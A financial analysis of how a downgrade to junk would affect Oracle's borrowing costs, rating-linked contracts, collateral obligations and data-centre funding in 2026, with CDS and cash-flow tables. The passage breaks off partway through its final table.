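In February 2026, investors placed more than $125 billion of orders for $25 billion of Oracle's bonds, the largest order book ever for a corporate bond sale, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026). Those orders are weaker evidence of demand after a fall to junk than their size suggests, because investors often ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only part of an order. More importantly, Oracle was selling investment-grade bonds, and some of the funds that placed those orders would be forced to sell after a fall to junk.

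The strongest reason to doubt that the market could absorb Oracle's bonds is that other companies might fall to junk at the same time. In the spring of 2026, JPMorgan counted $932 billion of investment-grade bonds with a BBB- rating from at least one agency, VanEck reports, and roughly a quarter of that was under review or otherwise at risk of a cut. S&P's later downgrade of Oracle would by itself have pushed the total past $1 trillion. Ford, which already has one junk rating, may need only one more downgrade to leave the investment-grade indexes for a third time.

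Some of these weak borrowers also share Oracle's risks. Scott reported in late November that traders were pricing both SpaceX's and Oracle's debt like junk. A slump in AI spending could hurt both companies, along with the lenders and landlords that finance data centres. Paramount is linked to Oracle through Larry Ellison, who has pledged to support its merger with Warner, according to Dubitsky. She fears that this pledge, combined with Oracle's need to sell shares, could drag down Oracle's share price. Paramount's bonds made up a tenth of ICE's fallen-angel index in March, so specialist buyers of Oracle's debt could already have a large investment that depends partly on Ellison's fortune.

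There would be buyers for Oracle's bonds at some price, so the claim that the market could not absorb them is too strong. In a calm market, after a long-expected downgrade, an extra half-point of yield for six months or so seems a reasonable guess. A forced seller of thirty-year bonds would then lose about 6%. If OpenAI failed and several AI borrowers were heading for junk together, the junk funds would be losing money on other holdings and might be facing withdrawals. An extra full point of yield would then be easy to imagine. On the same thirty-year bond, a rise from 7.70% to 8.70% would cut the price from $884 to $788, on top of whatever holders had already lost from the bad news.

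## How much more Oracle would pay to borrow

A fall to junk would probably add one or two percentage points to the interest rate on Oracle's new debt, or $100 million to $200 million a year for every $10 billion it borrowed. Oracle's borrowing rate has already risen by more than that. In November 2026 it paid 7.45% on notes due in 2031, three points more than on five-year notes in September 2025, although all three agencies still rated it investment grade.

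### Which debts would cost more

A downgrade would not change what Oracle pays on its existing fixed-rate bonds, which make up most of its debt. Bloomberg's index, which includes only fixed-rate bonds, contains $117 billion of Oracle debt, about 90% of what Oracle owed at the end of May.

On a floating-rate loan, Oracle pays a short-term market rate plus a margin. A downgrade raises what Oracle pays only if the contract ties the margin to Oracle's rating. Ranganathan reports that one such contract covers a $10 billion revolving credit, a loan that Oracle can draw, repay and draw again.

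Oracle would therefore pay a higher rate mainly when it replaced old debt or added new debt. The debt it had at the end of May falls due between 2026 and 2066, so only a small part needs replacing in any one year. Fitch expects about $10 billion to mature in fiscal 2028. If Oracle refinanced that much every year for five years, it would replace $50 billion, or nearly two-fifths of the May total, though the actual amounts will vary from year to year.

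Oracle's maturing debt carries a much lower interest rate than new debt would today. Duprey (2026), in *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default*, puts Oracle's interest expense at $1.4 billion for the three months to August, up 55% from a year earlier. At that pace Oracle pays about $5.6 billion a year, which is 4.3% of the $129.5 billion it owed in May. The true average rate may be a little higher, because accounting rules let companies count some interest on construction as part of the asset's cost instead of as interest expense.

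On 4 December Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report. If Oracle replaced $10 billion of debt carrying its average interest rate with new debt at 8.47%, the yearly interest on it would rise from about $430 million to about $850 million. Doing this every year for five years would add about $2.1 billion to Oracle's yearly interest. If a junk rating added another percentage point to the rate, the increase would be $2.6 billion, so Oracle would face about four-fifths of it even without falling to junk.

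### The notes of 2 November 2026

Oracle's most recent bond sale shows what lenders now charge it. The amounts and coupons below come from EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

| Due | Amount | Coupon | Interest a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $2.00 billion | 7.000% | $140 million |
| 2031 | $1.75 billion | 7.450% | $130 million |
| 2033 | $2.25 billion | 7.850% | $177 million |
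| 2037 | $2.50 billion | 8.000% | $200 million |
| 2046 | $1.50 billion | 8.650% | $130 million |
| Total | $10.00 billion | 7.77% on average | $777 million |

Oracle expected to receive about $10 billion after costs, so investors paid close to face value, and the coupons are close to the yields they demanded. The notes increase Oracle's borrowings by about 8% but its interest bill by 14%.

Oracle's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2025) shows that the company borrowed $3 billion for five years at 4.45% in September 2025. The comparable Treasury bond then yielded 3.71%, so Oracle paid only about three-quarters of a percentage point more than the US government. Long-term borrowing has become more expensive. Oracle paid 6.70% to borrow for thirty years in February and 8.65% to borrow for twenty years in November.

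Some of the rise may reflect higher interest rates in general. But the price of insuring Oracle's debt rose by more than a percentage point between November 2025 and late August 2026, so lenders have become more worried about Oracle itself.

The bond market was still open to technology companies. Microsoft, which has a AAA rating, sold $25 billion of notes on 29 October, four days before Oracle's sale. EconoTimes' *Oracle's $10B Stock, $10B Notes and Microsoft's $25B Notes Total $45B* (2026) reports, citing CNBC, that this was Microsoft's first major US bond sale since 2017. Investors also lent to Oracle, but at rates that look more like those on junk bonds.

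In August, Oracle's bonds yielded 7% to 8%, which Ranganathan described as normal for debt below investment grade. Four of the five November coupons fall in that range and the fifth is above it. The same report gives yields of 2.5% to 3.5% for Alphabet's and Amazon's bonds, but those figures may include bonds in other currencies, since a year earlier the US government itself was paying 3.7% to borrow for five years. The gap is therefore probably smaller than it looks. CDS prices are a fairer comparison, and in the summer they implied a difference of about 1.35 percentage points between Oracle and its peers.

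The November rates were soon out of date. The 8.47% yield on 4 December is a full percentage point above the coupon on the new 2031 notes. If the new notes are the 2031 bonds BriefTea refers to, their price had fallen within a month to about $959 per $1,000 of face value. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% the same day, after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's borrowing cost rose by about as much as a junk rating might add, though no agency had changed the company's rating.

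### What the price of default insurance implies

Oracle's CDS spreads have followed its troubles more closely than its ratings have. *What the Bond Market Knows*, a post on the investment blog spinelcapital, puts the five-year spread at roughly 108 basis points in November 2025. Cooper reported for Reuters that it reached 139 on 11 December after disappointing results, then the highest in at least five years. By late March 2026 it was close to 200.

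The price paused in the summer, then climbed much further. Duprey gives 377 basis points for 25 November, up 73% in three months. Eastmoney's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) gives 356 for the same date, but it appeared late in the morning in China, when it was still 24 November in New York, so its figure is probably the previous day's close. On 4 December the price rose 21 points to a record of almost 385.

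Traders often convert such prices into a probability of default. They usually assume that a defaulting company's bondholders recover 40 cents on the dollar, so the seller of the insurance has to cover the other 60. The yearly fee then breaks even for the seller if it equals the yearly chance of default multiplied by 60%. For a fee of 3.77%:

yearly chance of default = 3.77% ÷ 0.60 = 6.3%

chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5 × 0.0628) = 27%

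| Date | Five-year CDS, in basis points | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 108 | 9% |
| 11 December 2025 | 139 | 11% |
| 27 March 2026 | 198 | 15% |
| Peak reported on 4 August 2026 | 215 | 16% |
| 25 November 2026 | 377 | 27% |
| 4 December 2026 | 385 | 27% |

The implied chance of default depends heavily on the assumed recovery. An insurance price of 377 would imply a 21% chance of default if bondholders could expect 20 cents on the dollar, and 38% if they could expect 60 cents. With a higher recovery, insurers would lose less in a default, so the same price would imply that default was more likely. The higher recovery isn't absurd, because Oracle's software business would still be worth a good deal after a default.

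These percentages almost certainly overstate how likely investors think Oracle is to default. Historically, only a few percent of companies in the BBB range have defaulted within five years. Sellers of default insurance want to be paid for taking the risk, but the formula assumes they only want to break even. Suppose a seller thinks Oracle has a 10% chance of default and insures $10 million of its debt at 377 basis points. The expected payout is $600,000, while the fees come to almost $1.9 million if Oracle survives the five years. The seller may still consider this a fair price, because a payout would probably come during an AI slump, when the seller's other investments were also losing money.

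Many buyers of the insurance also own no Oracle bonds, and their buying pushes up its price. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that banks with construction loans linked to Oracle were buying its CDS to protect themselves. Trading came to about $9.2 billion in the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, compared with $410 million a year earlier, according to a Barclays strategist. Bloomberg's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) called Oracle's swaps the market's preferred way to hedge, or bet against, the AI boom. A fund worried about its chip shares might buy them without any particular opinion about Oracle's ability to repay.

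CDS prices are also an inexact guide to what Oracle pays on new bonds. S&P Global's *Not All Investment‑Grade Tech Credit Trades the Same* (2026) compared CDS prices with bond spreads for several technology companies. The spread on Oracle's five-year bonds ranged from 50 basis points above its CDS price to 18 below it, and this gap varied about twice as much as Meta's. At a CDS price of 377 basis points, gaps of that size would put the bond spread between 3.6 and 4.3 percentage points.

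### Have investors already priced in a fall?

If Oracle's bonds already trade like junk, a downgrade might change little besides the rating itself. International Financing Review, which Duprey cites, reported in November that the price of Oracle's credit default swaps implied a rating deep in junk territory.

The July downgrade also had surprisingly little effect on the price of insuring Oracle's debt. Oracle's CDS closed at 198.18 basis points on 27 March, according to Zhao's report for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高*. S&P cut the rating on 9 July, and the price stayed below its March level for the first week afterwards. It then rose about 10 basis points to close at 198.23, on a day when a new Chinese AI model was unsettling technology shares. Zhao writes that the downgrade directly raised Oracle's financing costs, but there is little sign of that in these prices.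 The price has risen much more since late August, with no further change in S&P's rating.

That is decent evidence that investors judge Oracle's finances without waiting for S&P. It is weaker evidence of what a fall to junk would do, because the July cut left Oracle at investment grade and forced hardly any investors to sell.

The phrase "priced like junk" also leaves out the uncertainty about whether Oracle will fall to junk. Suppose Oracle's five-year bonds would yield 7.5% if investors were sure it would stay investment grade, and 9.5% if they were sure it would not. If investors thought the two outcomes equally likely, the bonds would yield about 8.5%, close to the actual yield in early December. A fall to junk would then raise the yield by another percentage point.

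| Chance of a fall that investors see | Yield today | Increase if Oracle falls |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.0% | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 8.5% | 1.0 point |
| 75% | 9.0% | 0.5 points |
| 100% | 9.5% | None |

The yields of 7.5% and 9.5% are guesses, and nobody can observe how likely investors think a downgrade to junk is. But a downgrade would add nothing to Oracle's yield only if investors were already nearly certain of it, and their behaviour earlier in the year suggests that they weren't. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026), Oracle's debt had been "trading like junk" for weeks by the start of February. Then Oracle announced that it would raise about $25 billion of equity, and its bonds rallied. Anyone who took the earlier price as a forecast of a junk rating would have been wrong, at least for the rest of 2026.

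SpaceX is another reason for caution. Its CDS price was 296 basis points on 25 November, also deep in junk territory according to International Financing Review. Yet in July S&P rated it BBB+, two notches above Oracle, according to GlobalCapital's *Bond market could define AI's winners and losers*. It also had $93.5 billion in cash, more than its total liabilities. The agencies could be badly wrong about both companies, but given who has been buying the insurance, a large charge for general AI risk in both CDS prices seems likelier to explain most of the gap.

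Borrowing costs also differ among junk-rated companies. Insuring the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing but has no software business comparable to Oracle's, cost 1,314 basis points a year in late November. Duprey puts the implied chance of default within five years at 68%. Oracle is nowhere near that level, but its bonds could fall much further even though they already look like junk.

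### Forced selling and lost access

Investors can price in bad news more easily than a change in who is allowed to own the bonds. Forced selling after a fall to junk could therefore still raise yields by the half a percentage point suggested earlier for a calm market, or the full point for a slump.

But Oracle would pay the extra yield only on bonds it sold while forced selling was depressing prices. It had more than $36 billion of cash at the end of August, and its 2 November notes raised another $10 billion. If the forced selling depressed prices for six months, Oracle could probably wait before selling more bonds.

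Losing access to lenders is a bigger worry than paying a higher interest rate. Oracle would probably lose access to the commercial paper market first, and some of the funds that ordered its bonds in February could no longer lend to it.

The caps in junk indexes would make replacement lenders harder to find. Oracle's existing bonds would already exceed a 3% cap, so a new bond would not raise its weight in a capped index, and funds that follow the index would not need to buy more Oracle debt. Oracle would have to attract investors who wanted more of its debt than their index required. It would probably need to sell smaller amounts at a time and might have to offer collateral or promise to limit its other borrowing.

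Companies just above junk have sometimes paid less than this. *Exorbitant Privilege?*, a 2022 paper by the New York University economist Viral Acharya and several co-authors, argued that risky companies in this position had borrowed unusually cheaply since 2009. The Federal Reserve was buying huge amounts of government and mortgage bonds, which pushed other investors towards riskier debt. Many of them wanted the highest yield they could get without leaving investment grade, so they bought the bonds of the weakest companies that still qualified. These companies in effect received a subsidy, which they would lose if they fell to junk.

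Oracle seems to have lost most of that advantage already. A company with it would pay less than its risk justified, but Oracle's yields are much higher than its ratings would suggest. That supports the case that a downgrade would add little to what Oracle pays. Oracle may still have some of the advantage, though, if some buyers will lend to it at 8% only because it is investment grade. February's record orders suggest there were many such buyers then, and a fall to junk would show how many remain.

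### The yearly cost

The table shows what one or two extra percentage points of interest would cost Oracle on two amounts of new debt. Current interest is the $5.6 billion a year estimated above, and planned capital expenditure is $92.5 billion, the midpoint of Oracle's range for fiscal 2027.

| New debt | Extra rate | Extra interest a year | Compared with current interest | Compared with planned capital expenditure |
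|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 point | $100 million | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 2 points | $200 million | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| $40 billion | 1 point | $400 million | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| $40 billion | 2 points | $800 million | 14.3% | 0.9% |

The $10 billion cases roughly match what Oracle would borrow to refinance the debt due in fiscal 2028. The $40 billion cases are close to what it borrowed in fiscal 2026. Adding that much again would break Oracle's October promise to limit new fundraising, though refinancing doesn't count towards the limit.

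Even two extra percentage points of interest on $40 billion of debt, or $800 million a year, would cost Oracle less than a 1% overrun on its chips and buildings, or about $925 million. But Oracle would pay for the overrun once, while the extra interest would recur every year until the debt matures, reaching $8 billion over ten years.

Ordinary interest on the debt would cost Oracle far more than the extra interest caused by a junk rating. At 8.5%, roughly the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds in early December, $40 billion of debt would cost $3.4 billion a year and raise the company's current interest bill by about 60%. If a junk rating added two percentage points, the annual cost would be $4.2 billion. Oracle could not pass on either amount to customers with whom it has already agreed a fixed price, so those contracts would earn less than it expected when it signed them.

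## Contracts that depend on Oracle's rating

The known contract terms tied to Oracle's rating would cost it little if it fell to junk. Interest on its bank loans would rise by less than $90 million a year, and no known term lets noteholders demand repayment because of a downgrade alone. Collateral could tie up much more money. In July 2026, while still investment grade, Oracle said it might have to post $7 billion in collateral to get electricity for one campus in Wisconsin.

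A rating trigger is a contract term that changes price, collateral or rights when a rating falls to a stated level. The mildest kind raises the interest margin, so the borrower pays a little more each year. A demand for collateral is harder to meet because the borrower must find cash or a bank guarantee at once. A right to early repayment can bankrupt the borrower. Oracle's cash at the end of August, more than $36 billion, would not have been enough to repay $117 billion of bonds on demand. A company can also lose access to a market or a business partner after a downgrade, even if no contract provides for it.

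| Effect of a downgrade | Documented for Oracle | Only possible |
|---|---|---|
| Higher interest margin | A $10 billion revolving credit and a $5.1 billion term loan | Higher coupons on the Michigan campus notes |
| Demand for collateral | Electricity in Wisconsin, where the rule already applies | Other power, lease and supply contracts |
| Right to early repayment | None from a rating alone | A buyback offer after both a takeover and a fall to junk |
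| Loss of access | A smaller market for commercial paper since S&P's July cut | New data-centre leases and some customers |

Oracle has warned investors about most of these risks. Ranganathan notes that the warning came shortly before S&P's July downgrade and covered interest costs, short-term funding and data-centre leases. Oracle also said that a downgrade could increase the collateral it must post and make it ineligible for contracts with certain customers, but it gave no amounts.

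### The bank loans

The revolving credit lets Oracle borrow up to $10 billion from a group of banks until March 2031. It replaced a $6 billion facility in March 2026, and Oracle had drawn none of it by the end of May. Oracle also has a term loan, which it borrowed all at once and is repaying in instalments. Oracle can pay interest on both at SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight lending, plus a margin that depends on its credit rating.

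| | Revolving credit | Term loan |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed on 31 May 2026 | Nothing | $5.1 billion |
| Margin over SOFR, from best rating to worst | 0.875 to 1.5 points | 1.125 to 1.625 points |
| Yearly cost of moving across the whole range | $62.5 million if fully drawn | $26 million |
| Due | March 2031 | August 2027 |

The real increase would be smaller, because Oracle's rating was already well below the top of the scale. Oracle was paying 1.35 percentage points over SOFR on the term loan in May, so moving to the highest margin would add about $14 million a year. Oracle has used swaps to fix the SOFR part of the rate on $4.7 billion of the loan, but they do not protect it from a higher margin.

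The revolving credit would be most useful after a fall to junk. SOFR was about 3.7% at the end of May, so Oracle would have paid about 5.2% even at the highest margin. Oracle's 2031 bonds yielded 8.47% in early December. Unless short-term rates have risen a lot since May, borrowing $10 billion from the banks instead of the bond market would save it more than $300 million a year. The banks agreed to these margins before Oracle's bonds sold off, and Oracle has disclosed no term that would let them withdraw because of a junk rating.

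The banks could cancel the credit and demand immediate repayment of anything Oracle had drawn if it failed a financial test and did not fix the problem in time. At the end of every quarter, Oracle's EBITDA must be at least three times its net interest expense, which is roughly the interest it pays minus the interest it earns.

Oracle has plenty of room under this test. Its EBITDA was about $30 billion in fiscal 2026 and its net interest expense was $3.8 billion, for a ratio of almost 8. The contract defines both terms in its own way, so the official ratio may differ. Interest has since risen to about $6.4 billion a year, counting the November notes. If EBITDA had not grown, the ratio would now be 4.7. To reach the limit, Oracle would have to borrow about another $42 billion at 8.5% with no growth in EBITDA. That could happen if its data centres opened years late or OpenAI stopped paying,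 but a junk rating would not cause it.

Oracle can also extend the term loan by up to two years at its own option. After the scheduled instalments, about $4.6 billion will remain to be paid in fiscal 2028, nearly half of all its debt maturing that year. The extension would be very useful if Oracle could not sell bonds in 2027.

### The notes

Some companies' bonds have a step-up clause, which raises the coupon when the rating falls. A common version adds a quarter of a percentage point for each notch below investment grade. One such step would cost Oracle $25 million a year on the $10 billion of notes it sold in November, or about $290 million a year on all $117 billion of its index bonds.

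Oracle's notes probably have no such clause. In its accounts, Oracle says the interest on its bank loans depends on its rating, but it describes no such link for its notes. EconoTimes likewise describes the November notes as five fixed-rate series. The November prospectus gives the ratings Oracle expected for the notes, which match its current ones, according to 金融界's *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血”* (2026), a Chinese news report. Those ratings describe the notes at the time of sale and do not in themselves change the coupon.

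A downgrade alone usually doesn't force a company to repay its bonds early. Many investment-grade bonds require the company to offer to buy them back at 101% of face value if a new owner takes control and the rating falls to junk at about the same time. The clause protects lenders from a buyer who loads the company with debt. If Oracle's notes had this clause, a holder whose $1,000 bond had fallen to $884 could sell it back for $1,010 only if someone had taken over Oracle.

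Oracle's accounts mention no right of this kind for noteholders. They say that Oracle may choose to redeem its fixed-rate notes early, usually by paying a premium. Some of the notes may carry the usual takeover clause, but a fall to junk alone would not trigger it.

### Commercial paper

Oracle may already have lost access to part of the commercial paper market. A company that relies on these short-term loans must keep finding buyers, and most buyers use the agencies' short-term ratings to screen out borrowers that might get into trouble before the loan is due.

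The market for commercial paper rated A-1 or P-1 is deep, the market for A-2 and P-2 paper is smaller, and few investors buy A-3 paper. S&P's July downgrade left Oracle with an A-3 rating, but Moody's and Fitch still rate it P-2 and F2, which are equivalent to A-2.

Those two ratings matter because many investors' rules count ratings from more than one agency. An investor that needs any two ratings in the middle group can still buy Oracle's commercial paper, but one that requires A-2 from S&P or goes by the lowest rating cannot. Oracle can therefore probably still sell its paper, but to fewer investors and at a higher cost than in June.

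A one-notch downgrade by Moody's, from Baa2 to Baa3, would normally also lower Oracle's short-term rating to P-3. Oracle would then have only one short-term rating in the middle group, and most of the remaining buyers of its commercial paper would probably stop buying it. In that case, Oracle would lose access to the commercial paper market while all three agencies still rated it investment grade.

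Losing access to commercial paper would be awkward, but Oracle could afford it. Oracle can have up to $10 billion of commercial paper outstanding, but it had only $1.5 billion at the end of May, about 1% of its debt. It could repay that from cash or by drawing on its $10 billion revolving credit facility. At May's rates, borrowing the $1.5 billion from that facility at its highest margin would cost about $12 million a year more than the commercial paper.

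### The Michigan campus notes

Oracle's rating also affects debt that Oracle did not issue. Related Digital, a data-centre developer, and the investment firm Blackstone set up RD Michigan Property Owner I to build a 974-megawatt campus near Ann Arbor. The company sold $14 billion of notes to pay for it. The bond manager Pimco bought $10 billion of them, according to *Oracle Lands Financing for Michigan Data Center Project* (Oladimeji, 2026). The notes pay 7.5% and mature in 2045.

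Oracle will lease all four buildings, and the landlord will use the rent to pay noteholders. KBRA (2026), which rated the notes BBB in May, describes terms that strongly favour the landlord:

- Oracle's parent company guarantees the rent.
- Rent starts on a fixed date, and Oracle cannot cancel because a building is late.
- Oracle pays all the operating costs and has few ways to end the leases or reduce the rent.
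- The leases last long enough to repay the notes without a renewal.

Ranganathan writes that the funding for this campus is "explicitly linked" to Oracle's rating but does not explain how. One link KBRA describes is that it could downgrade the notes if the tenant's credit quality worsens, and could upgrade them once the campus is running if that quality improves. KBRA would use its own judgement and states no Oracle rating at which it must act. It mentions no increase in the coupon or right to early repayment in its announcement.

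On those terms, a fall to junk would hurt the noteholders first. Their notes would probably lose value, and insurers that own them might need more capital if KBRA also cut its rating to junk. Oracle's rent and the landlord's interest payments would not change.

A higher coupon would be difficult for the landlord to absorb. KBRA expects the project's income to average 1.14 times its debt payments, which leaves a thin cushion. Suppose the landlord repaid the notes in equal yearly instalments over 17 years:

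| Coupon | Yearly debt payment | Income available | Income ÷ payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | $1.48 billion | $1.69 billion | 1.14 |
| 8.5% | $1.59 billion | $1.69 billion | 1.07 |

One extra percentage point would use up half the cushion. If the notes have a step-up clause that KBRA did not mention, the leases would probably need to pass the cost on to Oracle as higher rent.

### The Wisconsin dispute

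The clearest example of Oracle having to post collateral because of its rating is in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where it is helping to develop a $15 billion campus. The local utility, We Energies, would need new power plants to supply the campus. If Oracle stopped paying, the utility's other customers could have to pay for those plants.

The state's Public Service Commission therefore approved special terms for We Energies' largest customers. Data-centre operators must pay for the plants built to serve them, and those rated below a set level must also post collateral. Milwaukee NNS gives that level as "AAA-", which is not a grade on S&P's scale and may be a mistake for A-. The level must be above BBB, because Oracle was already fighting the requirement in June, when S&P still rated it BBB.

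*Oracle faces a $7bn bill to power its Wisconsin AI hub* (Stan, 2026) reports Oracle's estimate that it might have to post $7 billion. Milwaukee NNS puts the cost at $100 million or more a year. Both figures probably describe the same requirement. Oracle could pay banks to guarantee the $7 billion, and $100 million a year would be a fee of about 1.4%, close to the margin on its revolving credit.

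In June, Oracle and We Energies both asked the commission to require less collateral (Schulz, 2026, *We Energies, Oracle Want Looser Financial Protections for Data Centers*). Oracle then sued the commission in county court and said the rules could push the project out of the state (Kaeding, 2026, *Oracle Sues Wisconsin Regulators Over Data Center Financing Rules*). In early July, the commission refused to reconsider the rules. In court, it accused Oracle of trying to dictate its own terms of service and bypass regulation.

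We Energies' lawyers argued that "tens of billions of dollars in Oracle's value" would have to disappear before Oracle's creditors lost anything. The cushion was even larger than that, because the summer fall in Oracle's share price erased roughly $370 billion of market value and creditors lost no payments. But the fall took only about two months, and a cushion that can shrink so quickly is not very reassuring.

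The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers, replied that an investment-grade rating gives little warning of trouble that may worsen fast, and that power plants left unpaid for could cost billions. The board has the better argument, because a plant lasts for decades while Oracle's own customers have signed for five years at most. If the commission waited for a junk rating, it would be asking for collateral when Oracle was least able to provide it.

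By late July the utility's parent company expected Oracle to comply. Its chief executive, Scott Lauber, told analysts that collateral would not be a "long-term" issue, according to WisBusiness' *WEC Energy Group CEO confident Oracle will meet collateral requirements* (2026). Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won't derail Port Washington data center* (2026) reported that the project was still on schedule. On 17 August, *Oracle Drops Lawsuit Opposing Wisconsin Data Center Credit Rules* (Kiefer, 2026) reported that Oracle had dropped the case. Its court challenge therefore ended without a ruling that the rules were unlawful.

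How Oracle posts the collateral matters for its rating. S&P probably would not subtract $7 billion of cash from Oracle's debt if Oracle posted it as collateral. In the earlier example of a company with leverage of 4.4, posting that much cash would raise the ratio to almost 4.6, above S&P's limit. Bank guarantees would avoid most of this effect, so Oracle has a strong reason to prefer them.

A fall to junk would not trigger the Wisconsin requirement, because Oracle's rating is already low enough to have done so. But it could make the guarantees more expensive. If the banks raised their fee from 1.4% to 2.5%, Oracle would pay another $77 million a year. The banks might also ask for some cash as security.

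Other states may not follow Wisconsin. In March, Michigan's regulator declined to revisit its approval of a power contract involving Oracle, OpenAI and the utility DTE Energy. But if four more campuses each required $7 billion, the total including Wisconsin would reach $35 billion, nearly all the cash Oracle held at the end of August.

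## Whether Oracle could keep building data centres

A junk rating alone probably would not stop construction. Oracle raised $40 billion between June and November 2026, and it should still have more than $20 billion of cash at the end of May 2027 if its customers pay on time. The following year looks tighter because S&P's forecasts imply that Oracle will need roughly $16 billion more by May 2028, and it would have to raise that money in a worse market if it were rated junk.

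### Where the money comes from

Oracle pays for its data centres with cash from operations, money raised by selling bonds and shares, contributions from customers, and credit from suppliers. Developers borrow to construct many of the buildings, then lease them to Oracle.

Oracle's operating cash flow, which was $32.0 billion in fiscal 2026, would hardly change at first, because customers would not stop paying for software support over a rating change. Bond sales would be affected most, since Oracle would pay more interest and probably have to sell bonds in smaller amounts. Selling shares would be easier, because few shareholders have rules about credit ratings, but the news that caused the downgrade would probably push the share price down.

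Some customers pay Oracle in advance to buy chips, and others buy the chips themselves and have Oracle run them. In its June results, Oracle (2026) put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion. A junk rating would make prepayment riskier for customers, who would become creditors if Oracle went bankrupt before delivering. A customer who owned the chips could move them to another data centre. Customers would therefore have a good reason to supply their own chips, which would still spare Oracle the cost of buying them, though Oracle would presumably earn less from each contract.

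Oracle already seems to be moving this way. In its September results, Oracle (2026) said it had booked more than $30 billion of AI contracts in three months, structured so that it did not have to raise more capital. The customers are probably paying for most of the chips.

A supplier that lets Oracle pay months after delivery is also lending it money. Chipmakers have a motive to lend that bond funds lack, because the loans help them sell chips. *Spotlight on Levered Chip Financing Heightens* (Sirois, 2026) describes Nvidia and AMD as "bankrolling the AI chip boom". But supplier credit could shrink faster after a downgrade than any of Oracle's other sources of money, because suppliers can quickly shorten their payment terms when they get nervous. To use invented numbers, suppose Oracle bought $5 billion of equipment a month and had 90 days to pay, and so usually owed $15 billion. If suppliers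 cut the period to 30 days, Oracle would soon have to find an extra $10 billion.

### The October ceiling and the November sale

On 28 October 2026, at an investor day in Las Vegas, Oracle set a $20 billion limit on the new money it would raise from capital markets in fiscal 2027 to 2030. EconoTimes reports that Oracle expected to raise half from shares and half from debt, and that refinancing does not count towards the limit. The limit also excludes the $20 billion of shares Oracle had sold over the summer. Oracle (2026) targeted revenue of at least $225 billion in fiscal 2030, which would require growth of more than 35% a year.

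Oracle also forecast that its free cash flow would turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029 (Ehsan, 2026, *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*). Hilary Maxson, the chief financial officer, called the $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle". The shares rose almost 11% that day to $144.54, adding more than $40 billion to Oracle's market value (Prior, 2026, *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Adds $40 Billion In Market Value*).

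Five days later, on 2 November, Oracle used the whole allowance. It sold 86.2 million shares at $116 each, along with $10 billion of notes at coupons of 7% to 8.65%. At the 28 October share price, it could have raised the same $10 billion in equity by selling 69 million shares. Ehsan's *5 Days After Promising to Limit Fundraising, Oracle Hit the Limit* reports that Oracle also agreed not to sell more shares for 60 days, with some exceptions. If Oracle fell to junk before January 2027, it might have to wait to sell more.

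Oracle has promised to stay under the ceiling but is not contractually bound to do so. Its June forecast that it would issue no more debt in calendar 2026 lasted less than five months. The ceiling also excludes supplier credit, customer prepayments and developers' borrowing, so Oracle could keep its promise while its obligations grew.

Oracle's forecast of how much it would need to raise in total has been more accurate so far. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, told analysts who expected it to raise upwards of $100 billion that it would need "less, if not substantially less" (Fortune, 2026). Oracle has raised about $70 billion from bonds and shares since then, so he will have been right if November's sale was the last.

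According to Eastmoney, Moody's reports that Oracle expects to be self-funding by fiscal 2029. Fitch does not expect Oracle to raise much more capital before then, but S&P said in July that it expected Oracle to do so.

### Sources and uses of cash in fiscal 2027

The table compares what Oracle plans to spend in the year to May 2027 with the money it had secured by early November. Capital expenditure is the midpoint of Oracle's range. The dividend figure assumes Oracle keeps paying $0.50 a share each quarter.

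| Fiscal 2027 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| **Uses** | |
| Capital expenditure | 92.5 |
| Dividends | 6.1 |
| Total | 98.6 |
| **Sources** | |
| Operating cash, June to August, including prepayments | 23.0 |
| Shares sold over the summer | 19.9 |
| Shares sold on 2 November | 9.9 |
| Notes sold on 2 November | 10.0 |
| Still to come from operations, customers, suppliers or savings | 35.8 |
| Total | 98.6 |

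Oracle had therefore covered almost two-thirds of the year's needs with six months left. The table leaves out debt repayments, on the assumption that Oracle replaces old debt with new.

The missing $35.8 billion looks achievable. Operating cash flow in the first quarter was up 184% on a year earlier, so the earlier quarter must have brought in about $8.1 billion. The other nine months of fiscal 2026 brought in about $23.9 billion. Oracle also expects customers to contribute $20 billion to $25 billion this year. At most $10.5 billion of that arrived between June and August, the difference between Oracle's total capital expenditure and its own net measure. If customers contribute $22.5 billion, the midpoint of the range, at least $12 billion should still be to come. If operating cash flow in the remaining nine months matches last year's $23.9 billion, the two sources would together provide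 about $35.9 billion.

The match is partly luck. Some of last year's operating cash was also prepayment, so the estimate may count a little of the customers' money twice. But it assumes no growth in Oracle's ordinary business, although revenue is up 30%.

### If customers pay late or bond markets close

The best starting point for a test is the $36.4 billion of cash Oracle held at the end of August, which already reflects the summer's share sale and spending. In the next table, "late" means that the remaining $12 billion of customer money slips past May 2027. "Closed" means that Oracle can't sell bonds for two quarters and has to repay $5 billion of maturing debt from cash. The $5 billion is half of what Fitch expects to fall due in fiscal 2028, so it is only a rough estimate of the debt maturing in an average six months.

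| September 2026 to May 2027, in billions of dollars | As planned | Customers late | Bond market closed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash at the end of August | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| November shares and notes | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
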